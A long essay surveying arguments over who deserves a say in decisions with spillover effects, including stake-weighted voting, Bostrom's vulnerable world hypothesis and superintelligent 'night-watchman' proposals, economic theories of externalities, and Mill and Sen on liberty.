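If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The vote therefore selects the option that is better by this measure of social good. It also avoids the cycles that can arise under simple majority rule, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

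Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes in proportion to stakes, but their aim is to give people control over their own lives. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, and each person strongly supports a different proposal and slightly opposes the other two. Every proposal would fail two to one if votes were equal, but with weighted votes all three pass, and each person gets the result that matters most to them.

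Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of measuring stakes, which depends on a theory of social justice. They describe one person whose life plans depend on a decision and another whom it barely affects. If the first is already as well off as justice requires and the second is slightly below that level, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's measure gives the second person the larger stake. Angell and Huseby reasonably find this implausible. They also object that people disagree about justice, and that building one theory of it into the voting weights takes the question away from the voters.

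Nozick's suitors are a problem for both versions. Suppose the woman would rather marry none of the four, and her stake is 10 while each man's is 4. If the men would all prefer a chance of marrying her to none, they can outvote her by 16 to 10 on whether she must choose one of them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive individual rights from the idea that some decisions matter only to one person, but this decision matters to five. Angell and Huseby can avoid the result because they exclude offensive interests and don't let any vote override an adequate set of individual rights, but then those rights protect her rather than the weights.

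Stakes are also hard to measure. Goodin points out that if officials asked people how much they had at stake, people would exaggerate to gain votes. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting the information might be very difficult and might intrude too far on people's privacy. A superintelligence could perhaps estimate stakes without relying on self-reports, but it would probably need even more information about people's lives. It would also still need a definition of a stake. Lagerspetz argues that much of ordinary politics is disagreement about which interests a decision affects, how badly, and how to balance them fairly. Officials would have to settle those disputes before they could weight the votes meant to settle them.

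Weighted voting also has an unattractive history. Lagerspetz describes Swedish and Finnish local elections in which voters had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid. Prussia divided voters by tax into three classes that each chose a third of the electors, so the top two classes, with 13 to 20 per cent of adult men, could dominate politics. Defenders of these systems said public decisions affected the rich more. Angell and Huseby answer that the money at stake is a poor measure of an interest. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life. But they accept that some rich people would end up with more influence than some poor people.

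Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed a scheme that is easier to run, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. Nobody has to compare one person's stakes with another's. But a person whose life depends on many public decisions has to split that power among them, while a person who depends on only one can use all of it there.

Weighting need not involve votes. In the same volume as Goodin's chapter, Warren distinguishes equal rights, such as the vote, from claims that vary with what a person needs in order to develop and to govern their own life. Democracies already meet some of these varying claims, for example by providing free schooling only to children of school age and by consulting the people a policy will affect most. Fung and Gray cite Dahl's observation that the New York metropolitan region had 1,467 political entities,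 which he explained partly by the wish to give influence to the people with most at stake. Such bodies match influence to stakes only roughly, but they don't require officials to estimate each person's stake.

### A say for people whom the decision binds

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people a decision binds. During the French Revolution, the feminist Olympe de Gouges argued that since women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. Lagerspetz uses her argument to illustrate the principle, which he thinks did more than the all-affected principle to extend the vote.

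A government usually knows whom its laws bind before it passes them, so this principle avoids Goodin's problem of timing. It also gives no say to the suitors or the musicians in Nozick's examples. The woman's refusal disappoints the suitors but does not place them under her authority, and Toscanini's retirement does not oblige the musicians to obey him. For the same reason, most distant effects of ordinary choices do not give anyone a say. Someone who buys bread may affect the price of wheat abroad, but gives no orders to anyone there.

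The main drawback of the all-subjected principle is that a law can seriously harm people it does not bind. Frazer gives the example of people harmed by another country's pollution. If a country lets its factories poison a river, the law binds the factory owners but not the villagers across the border who drink the water. The principle therefore gives the owners a vote on the law but denies one to the villagers, the kind of people the spillover test was designed to include.

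It can also include people who have almost nothing at stake. Frazer notes that people who never drive help set parking rules, and he recalls Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. He still sees some value in equal subjection because it gives citizens equal standing in at least one respect.

The principle also extends the electorate beyond national borders. In his 2024 chapter, Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks anywhere in the world. If those laws bind everyone, the principle gives everyone a vote on them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties, and that it works best as one part of the all-affected principle. That would give the villagers a vote again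 but also bring back the question of which other effects count.

The all-subjected principle is also of limited use to the interdependence argument because it applies only where someone already has authority. If a world authority made laws for everyone, everyone would be entitled to a vote on them, but the principle gives no reason to create such an authority.

### A right to be heard

Lagerspetz would keep a weaker version of the all-affected principle. He thinks that in most contexts, people whose lives a decision significantly affects have at least a provisional right to put their views to those making it. Depending on the case, this could mean a right to information, consultation, an appeal or a lawsuit. Villagers downstream of a factory could then challenge its permit without getting a vote in the country that issued it. The weakness of a right to be heard is that the same people still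 make the decision, and they can listen carefully and then go ahead anyway.

Lagerspetz thinks that some problems, such as global warming, may be impossible to solve without global institutions that have coercive powers, and that these institutions may need democratic elements to prevent abuse. This argument would support such institutions only for problems that governments cannot solve on their own.

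## Global authority over choices that could ruin everyone

The case for global authority is strongest where a few people's actions could destroy everyone. Only a global authority would cover everyone affected. A uniform policy is also less of a problem here, because almost everyone agrees that nobody should take such actions. Even Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher who would leave most spillovers to bargaining, makes an exception for catastrophic risks.

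### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the materials. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy a city, whether out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

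The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

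- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

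Changing any of these features or halting technological development might help, but Bostrom thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not be enough if a single remaining fanatic could cause the disaster. That leaves far better policing and far stronger global governance, and which the world would need depends on what goes wrong.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
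|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment unexpectedly starts converting the planet into another form of matter | More caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

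Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, every country would have to prevent it. If each of 195 governments had a one in a thousand chance per year of letting such an attack through, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 18 per cent a year. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens in these circumstances, even on constitutional privacy grounds, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

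### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that a million people or groups are able to cause ruin, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Over ten years the risk is about 63 per cent, and over fifty years it is more than 99 per cent. A government that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, but the risk over a century would still be about 9.5 per cent.

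Well-meaning people can cause a catastrophe. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which people who share the same goals judge the evidence differently, and the one who most underestimates a danger decides the outcome for everyone. If ten laboratories can each publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent.

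Each actor's share of the risk is large, even though the probability looks tiny. A one in ten million annual chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths a year. These choices are therefore very different from buying bread, which slightly changes the price of wheat.

The calculation assumes that ruin is possible and that we know roughly how likely each actor is to cause it. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that any such technology can exist, the risk in the first year is just under 1 per cent, and the cumulative risk never exceeds 10 per cent, however many years pass. That is far below the near-certainty the simple formula gives, but it would still justify a great deal of prevention.

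### Why nobody can put it right afterwards

Compensation, which Goodin suggested as a protection for outsiders, cannot work if the harm kills the victims, the culprit and the judges. Even a catastrophe that some people survived could cost far more than the culprit owned, and the threat of having to pay would not deter someone willing to die. A government could discourage careless experiments by charging people in advance for the risks they impose, but a person who wanted to cause ruin would pay the charge or evade it.

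Regulators often improve their rules by learning from accidents, but this works only if someone survives the accident. Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons. The yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but scientists could correct the mistake. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, others had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct the error.

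This reasoning does not apply to every worldwide harm. Greenhouse gases take time to reach dangerous levels, so, as Bostrom points out, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Governments need to stop every act in advance only when one act, or a handful, would be enough to cause catastrophe.

### From dangerous materials to ordinary conduct

Bostrom argues only for policing that can suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and for global institutions that can solve coordination problems where failure would devastate civilisation. His argument doesn't justify making states cooperate on anything else, let alone regulating local matters such as a town's street market.

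People who agree that nobody should destroy the world still disagree about what governments may do to prevent it. How intrusive governments would have to be depends largely on what the dangerous act requires. If it needs enriched uranium, inspectors can watch a small number of plants and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom suggests a similar approach to biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody could buy a machine to make it at home. If the act needs only glass, metal and a battery, which anyone can get, the authorities have to watch people instead of materials.

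Bostrom describes what that might involve in his "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and reports suspicious behaviour to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

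He adds that the system would probably save money overall because it would also help the police with ordinary crime. This benefit also shows how a system's narrow purpose can spread. Once the cameras are running, using them against burglars costs almost nothing extra, and a government that declines has to explain why to the victims. But catching burglars could never have justified putting a camera around everyone's neck, so the agreement that made the system acceptable does not cover this use.

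The duties in one proposal to give the job to a superintelligence spread in much the same way. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* borrows its name from Nozick's night-watchman state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. The system would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and it would control the development of rival superintelligences so that it could keep doing so. It would also prevent premature claims to other parts of the galaxy and underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries. An authority that judges which negotiating tactics are fair is no longer dealing only with threats to humanity's survival, even if someone could defend each added duty as a way to keep the peace.

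A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He acknowledges that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever later gained control of the system could switch it on. People would also have to accept the system before anyone could show them the danger.

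### Error, repression and tyranny

Plotters are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly accuse innocent people. If one of the same million actors attempts to cause ruin about every ten years, a detector that never missed a plotter but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 a year. False alarms would be much easier to accept if they led only to a brief conversation, but a conversation may not stop someone determined to kill millions.

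Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković names this possibility after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and that governments should therefore avoid policies that make totalitarianism more likely. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies.

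A novel is weak evidence of how many people would be willing to devastate civilisation. Bostrom also argues that halving their number might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one such person or thousands, so doubling or halving their number would seldom be decisive. By the same reasoning, repression that doubled their number would add only modestly to the risk, but repression that multiplied it many times over would add much more.

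The most serious objection to a global authority is that it could become a tyranny. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that surveillance could also help to catch people plotting a coup. But it adds that a global government's constitution might last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no rival states and AI could help to entrench it. A global authority's mistakes might therefore be as hard to reverse as the disasters it was created to prevent. If the authority removed all risk of ruin but had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of becoming one within a century.

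Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. He suggests designing surveillance to require the consent of several independent parties and to show officials only the information they need. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

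Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well. He claims only to have found one more reason in their favour, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in some laboratories, better disease monitoring and air filtration. These would not protect against every black ball, but they don't require watching the whole population.

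His argument also doesn't require that the people governed have a say. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Anyone who thinks that people at risk of death are entitled to a say, and not just to protection, needs a further argument about who should control the authority.

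### Rival AI developers and distant stars

Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could create the same kind of danger as a safe first strike. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers how little a country that won such a race could intervene in other countries while still keeping the world stable. That question is more useful than whether the danger is global, because it concerns how much authority the danger justifies.

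Jordan Stone extends the argument to settlements around other stars in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). He argues that spreading out protects a civilisation from local disasters but creates more places where someone could start a disaster that spreads everywhere. One possible example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) explain that, according to current physics models, the changed region would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a hundred million star systems each had a one in a billion chance per century of triggering such a disaster, the total risk would again be about 9.5 per cent, this time per century.

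Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star carry a superintelligence that enforces a short universal code. A distant capital could not punish crimes in time, because news of them could take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. The superintelligence would stop the settlers from destroying the universe, seizing other people's resources or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise let them govern themselves. It would have to remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and allow no further spacecraft to leave without a copy of itself.

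Forethought itself raises the best objection to this proposal. If every watchman has the same design, a single flaw could affect every settlement at once. Using different designs would contain some failures but make others more likely. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed is nearly 10 per cent. A flaw that makes the watchman a tyrant would harm only the settlements with that design, but a flaw that lets someone trigger vacuum decay could destroy every settlement.

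Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It expects such guarantees to become possible eventually. But the plan already includes possible extra duties, such as enforcing contracts and collecting taxes for public goods, so people would still have to decide how narrow the code should be, even if it were enforced perfectly.

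A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests expanding within the solar system first, giving people ten times more resources at each step and watching what goes wrong. This could expose a badly written code while people were still close enough to change it. It would help much less with a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

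## Counting only some kinds of effect

Many economists and liberal philosophers accept that people's lives are interdependent but deny that most of the resulting effects give outsiders a claim. Almost everyone agrees that an engineered virus is the whole world's business, but far fewer people think the same of a bonfire, a bakery or a novel, though these also affect people who had no part in the choice. These critics accept the second step of the interdependence argument only for certain kinds of effect, so they have to specify which.

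Economists have to limit which effects they count because, as the textbook chapter *The Problem of Externalities* points out, almost any important economic activity affects third parties. They set aside effects whose correction would bring no net gain, and effects that work only through prices. Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill also set aside other people's disapproval. These exclusions remove many effects, though each has weaknesses.

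### Effects worth correcting

Suppose a man lights a bonfire that is worth 30 to him, and his neighbour would pay at most 10 to be rid of the smoke. The smoke is an externality, but no deal to stop the fire could leave both better off, because the man would not give it up for less than 30. If the neighbour would pay up to 40, any payment between 30 and 40 would leave both better off, and they would have a gain of 10 to share.

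In *Externality* (1962), Buchanan and Stubblebine used this difference to define Pareto-relevant externalities. An externality is Pareto-relevant if changing the activity could make the affected person better off without making the person who causes it worse off. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient when no change could help one person without hurting another.

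They applied the definition to small changes in an activity as well as to the whole activity. This matters because an owner whose fire would last three hours, for example, could burn for less time instead of not burning at all.

| Hour | Worth to the owner | Cost to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 2 |
| Second | 11 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 5 |

The whole fire is still worth 30 to the owner and costs the neighbour 10. But the third hour costs the neighbour more than it is worth to the owner, so the neighbour could pay him between 2 and 5 to put the fire out early. After that, no further change is worth making, though the remaining smoke still costs the neighbour 5. Externalities can therefore remain after people have taken every available gain. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that finding an externality does not always create even "a prima facie case for intervention".

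This applies to welcome effects too. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem describes a hypothetical gardener who has spent thousands of dollars on a front garden that delights the whole street. If a grateful neighbour gave the gardener $20, the gardener might keep the money and plant nothing more, having already planted almost everything worth planting.

If only Pareto-relevant effects gave outsiders a claim, most everyday effects would no longer count in the interdependence argument. For example, a wedding that keeps the neighbours awake for one night usually matters far more to the couple than to the neighbours.

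Sums of money can mislead, though. A poor neighbour with asthma may offer only 10 to stop the bonfire because she has no more to spare. If the law gave her a right to clean air, she might refuse to allow the fire for less than 50, and then no deal could improve on having no fire. So whether an effect is worth correcting can depend on who starts with the right.

Efficiency is also different from what people owe one another. If a factory earns 30 from work that makes a neighbour's child ill, and the harm is valued at 10, stopping the work would lose more than it saved, so there would be no gain to share. Most people would still think the family had a claim to compensation, or at least to a hearing.

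The test also does not exclude effects just because they are small. If the smoke drifts over a thousand houses and costs each household 0.04, the total is 40 and the fire is Pareto-relevant, although no household would bother to complain. Whether effects that small should count is a separate dispute.

### A new bakery

Suppose a town buys 100 loaves a day at 5 each, and a new bakery brings the price down to 4. On those 100 loaves, the sellers lose 100 a day and the buyers gain 100. Economists such as Laffont (2018) leave this kind of price effect out of the definition of an externality.

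Cheaper bread also changes what people do. Suppose they now buy 110 loaves. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) explains why this hardly matters when a price change is small. A household already buying the amount that suited it best gains almost nothing from another loaf, because its last loaf was only just worth the price. Likewise, a baker whose last loaf only just covered its cost loses almost nothing by not selling it.

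In the town, the lower price moves 100 from sellers to buyers, and buyers value the ten extra loaves at about 5 more than they pay for them. If the price had fallen by only 0.10 and people had bought one extra loaf, 10 would have moved and the net gain would have been about 0.05. A price change a tenth as large therefore produces a net gain a hundredth as large.

The losses do harm even when other people's gains match them. If the established baker loses 100 a day while a hundred customers save 1 each, his family still has less to live on. The usual reason for denying him a veto is that he entered a market in which anyone else could also sell bread, and he probably took customers from somebody when he opened.

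### When price effects do not cancel

Gains and losses from price changes cancel only if buyers and sellers take prices as given and choose what suits them best, supply equals demand, and prices reflect real costs. Economists already knew that price effects matter when monopolies, taxes or pollution distort an economy. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that they also matter when information is imperfect or markets are missing, and that these problems affect "for practical purposes, all economies".

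Suppose 10,000 households buy fire insurance from companies that cannot observe how careful they are. If one household takes more care, it saves insurers 100 a year on average, and competition passes the saving on by lowering each household's premium by 0.01. The careful household bears all the trouble and gets back almost none of the saving, so most households take too little care. Someone who smokes in bed while drunk makes thousands of strangers slightly poorer, purely through the price of insurance.

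Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that a small tax on alcohol, or a small subsidy for fire extinguishers, would improve welfare in such a market. Officials could measure the gain by the fall in insurance payouts.

Hiring raises a similar problem when employers cannot tell good workers from bad ones. Suppose 50 workers produce 20 units a day each and 50 others produce 10, so the average is 15. If a small wage subsidy attracts ten more of the better workers, the average rises to about 15.5, and every firm that hires from this pool benefits. The workers have already weighed what they would give up by taking the job, so anything that raises average quality this way is an improvement.

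In the general model, z stands for anything other than prices that affects a household or a firm, such as pollution, the average quality of workers or the average care that policyholders take. Greenwald and Stiglitz ask whether a small tax t could raise some revenue R even after the government had compensated everyone who lost by it. Starting from no taxes, the answer is

dR/dt = Π − B.

Here Π is the effect on firms' profits of the changes in z that the tax causes, and B is the extra income households would need to make up for those changes. Ordinary price effects have dropped out. If the tax leaves every z unchanged, both terms are zero and there is no gain from the tax. Otherwise Π and B would cancel only by coincidence, so some small tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

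Missing markets have similar consequences, as Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) had already argued in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. Their argument concerns markets in which people insure against particular events, such as a bad harvest. Few farmers can insure against everything that might move the price of wheat. When merchants store more grain, they change how far next year's price will swing, and so how much risk farmers and millers carry. Each merchant takes those swings as given and ignores how they affect other people.

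A single person's influence on prices can still matter in a large market. If 10,000 people each buy a loaf, one more purchase might raise the price by 0.0001, and if ten million people do, by only 0.0000001. But the smaller increase affects a thousand times as many people, so the total is 1 in both cases. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that the part of the effect that does not cancel also persists as the economy grows.

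So we cannot dismiss all price effects as transfers, and even the purchase of a loaf may leave strangers with a small net gain or loss. This supports the premise of the interdependence argument much more than its conclusion. Greenwald and Stiglitz recommend taxes and subsidies on broad classes of goods, which leave people free to choose what to buy. They also admit that their simple prescriptions no longer hold when several distortions occur together, and they do not address the politics of introducing such taxes.

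A superintelligence might be able to calculate the right tax on everything. If so, it would find far more price effects worth correcting than any finance ministry can, and anyone who wanted to exclude those effects would need a different reason. One possible reason is that nobody has a right to the prices they are used to. This is a good answer to the established baker, but a weaker one to a policyholder whose premiums are higher because other people are careless.

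### Mill and the drunkard

Buchanan and Stubblebine's test also counts people's dislike of how others live. If a man would pay 20 to stop his neighbour from reading a book, and reading it is worth 15 to the neighbour, then stopping the reading creates a gain of 5 for them to share, just as stopping smoke might. Anyone who would still leave the neighbour free to read has to exclude some kinds of effect, however large they are.

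John Stuart Mill defended such an exclusion in *On Liberty* (1859), but first set out the interdependence argument against it. According to this objection, no person is "an entirely isolated being". A man who wastes his property harms those who depended on it and reduces the community's resources. If he ruins his health, he may become a burden on others and can no longer do his share. Even if he harms nobody directly, other people may follow his example.

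Mill accepts that these effects occur. He replies that society may act when a person violates "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody, or causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. A man who drinks away the money he owes has wronged his creditors, but he would have wronged them just as much by putting it into the most prudent investment. The law may punish him for not paying his debts, but not for drinking. Mill would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier or a policeman who was drunk on duty.

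The remaining effects are what Mill calls "constructive" injury, the harm society supposedly suffers from conduct that breaks no specific duty and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except the one responsible. He thinks society can bear this harm for the sake of freedom. He adds that society has already had each person's whole childhood to teach them to behave rationally.

Mill gives no weight to nosy preferences. He sees "no parity" between a person's attachment to his own opinion and someone else's offence at his holding it, just as he sees none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. He also thinks that a majority is quite as likely to be wrong as right when it regulates how other people live, and that it often considers only its own taste. When it regulates conduct that affects itself, it at least has to judge only its own interests.

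Mill's examples include a Muslim majority that bans eating pork throughout a country, Spanish law that allowed only Catholic public worship, and the Puritans who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. Mill did not doubt that such majorities were sincere. He thought that anyone who accepted the principle behind one of these bans could not reasonably object when a different majority used it against them.

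Some of Mill's contemporaries used indirect effects to claim control over private conduct. The secretary of the Alliance, an association that wanted to ban the sale of alcohol in Britain, claimed a right to legislate whenever another person's "social act" invaded his "social rights". He argued that the drink trade threatened his security by creating disorder, caused misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and endangered his moral development. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else act exactly as they ought in every respect. He thought it would justify any violation of liberty.

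Mill's own line can move, however, because he counts as rights the interests that law or "tacit understanding" ought to protect, and people disagree about which interests those are. Once taxpayers fund hospitals, a government could declare a duty to stay healthy, and eating an unhealthy dinner would then violate an obligation. Mill objects to punishing people for becoming less able to provide benefits that society claims no right to demand, but this government would claim that right.

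The line also depends on which effects people can trace. A man's drinking causes only constructive injury as long as nobody can identify who bears the cost. A superintelligence might calculate that it will cost the woman next door £4 a year, and the damage would then be definite and its victim identifiable. Mill also requires the hurt to be "perceptible", which would still exclude this effect if the woman herself must be able to perceive it, but not if it is enough that the system can.

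### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that protecting people from nosy preferences can conflict with giving everyone what they want. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
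| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather endure reading the book himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

Now suppose that society follows two rules. Each man decides whether he himself reads the book, and if both men prefer one outcome to another, society prefers it too. Economists call the second rule the Pareto principle. Together they have these results:

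- Prude would rather not read the book, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
- Lewd would rather read it than not, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
- Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

Society therefore prefers nobody to Prude, Prude to Lewd, and Lewd to nobody. Whichever outcome it chooses, it prefers another one. Sen proved more generally that if people may have any preferences, no method of social choice can always satisfy the Pareto principle while giving at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

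The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would prefer a different outcome.

Sen's result poses a problem for economists who evaluate laws by how well they satisfy people's preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that these economists normally assume any reasonable notion of social welfare respects the Pareto principle. They must either relax that assumption or sometimes override even basic rights, such as the right to read a book that others disapprove of.

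Prude and Lewd could instead make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Both would prefer this to the result of each doing as he likes. But once Lewd had kept his side of the contract, Prude would rather not read the book, so somebody would have to check what Prude was doing in his own home.

Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, suggest another way out, which gives a person the final say over a choice only if it does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In Sen's example, both men would probably lose their rights. If Lewd reads the book when otherwise nobody would, Prude gets his worst outcome instead of his best. If Prude refuses to read it and nobody else reads it, Lewd also gets his worst outcome instead of his best. The difficulty is that people could gain control over others by minding more about what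 those others do.

Allowing for different descriptions of the same act does not solve the problem either. Prude might see a neighbour being corrupted where Lewd sees a pleasant evening with a book. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when a theory allows for such differences.

Someone who follows Mill can keep both men's rights and accept that Lewd will read the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. This seems a small sacrifice when the only wishes ignored are Prude's to protect Lewd and Lewd's to embarrass Prude. It would be harder to accept if society ignored someone's concern for a person who was suffering.

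### Cruelty in another community

People who learn that parents in a distant settlement beat their children may want them to stop. This preference concerns how strangers behave, but it is not merely nosy, because the children have a complaint of their own. Mill's principle does not protect the parents either, because it covers conduct that affects only the person responsible or other adults who accept it.

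Mormon polygamy was a harder case for Mill, who thought it chained one half of the community for the benefit of the other. He still rejected a proposal for a "civilizade" to abolish it. The Mormons had moved to a remote desert, and he thought outsiders should leave them alone there as long as they attacked no other nation and let dissatisfied members leave. Outsiders could send missionaries, but they could not use force unless the people who suffered under the practice asked for help.

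Mill's conditions are reasonable but hard to apply, and the victims who most need outsiders to act are often the least able to meet them. Mill himself explained that custom taught women to regard marriage as the one thing they needed, so their failure to ask for help is weak evidence that they were content. A young child cannot leave a community, a prisoner may be unable to appeal to anyone outside it, and an animal cannot ask for help.

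The spillover test would also let a community decide for itself about cruelty within it, since the victims and the people who mistreat them live in the same place. Only outsiders' distress crosses the boundary. But if distress counts as a spillover, cruelty anywhere affects everyone who hears of it, and a book that enough people find disgusting has spillovers too.

In *Moral public goods* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano shows how such concern for others can justify collective action. He imagines a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so an extra coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble.

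Christiano describes a kingdom with 1,000 nobles, each of whom cares a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself. A coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, so giving one away is worth only a hundredth as much to a noble as keeping it. But if a tax takes a coin from every noble, the peasants receive 1,000 coins, and each noble values this ten times as much as the coin he loses. So the nobles would all vote for the tax even though none of them would donate. Christiano calls redistribution in this kingdom a moral public good.

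The same reasoning can support action above the national level. Christiano suggests that if people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might spend 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, but all of them might prefer an agreement to spend 50 per cent.

A reader of the post objected that governments coordinate much more on pollution and disease than on foreign aid, which may mean that few people care enough about distant poverty. Another reader cited the international target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income as aid. The first replied that aid had fallen as a share of income since 1960.

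Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a much richer future. In one example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. They value spending on simulated copies of themselves five billion times as much as equal spending on goals that everyone shares. Acting separately, they spend nothing on the shared goals. If they all agree to contribute, $10 billion goes to the shared goals for every dollar each person gives, and they spend $99 trillion on those goals in total. With fewer than five billion people, even a perfect agreement would put no money toward the shared goals.

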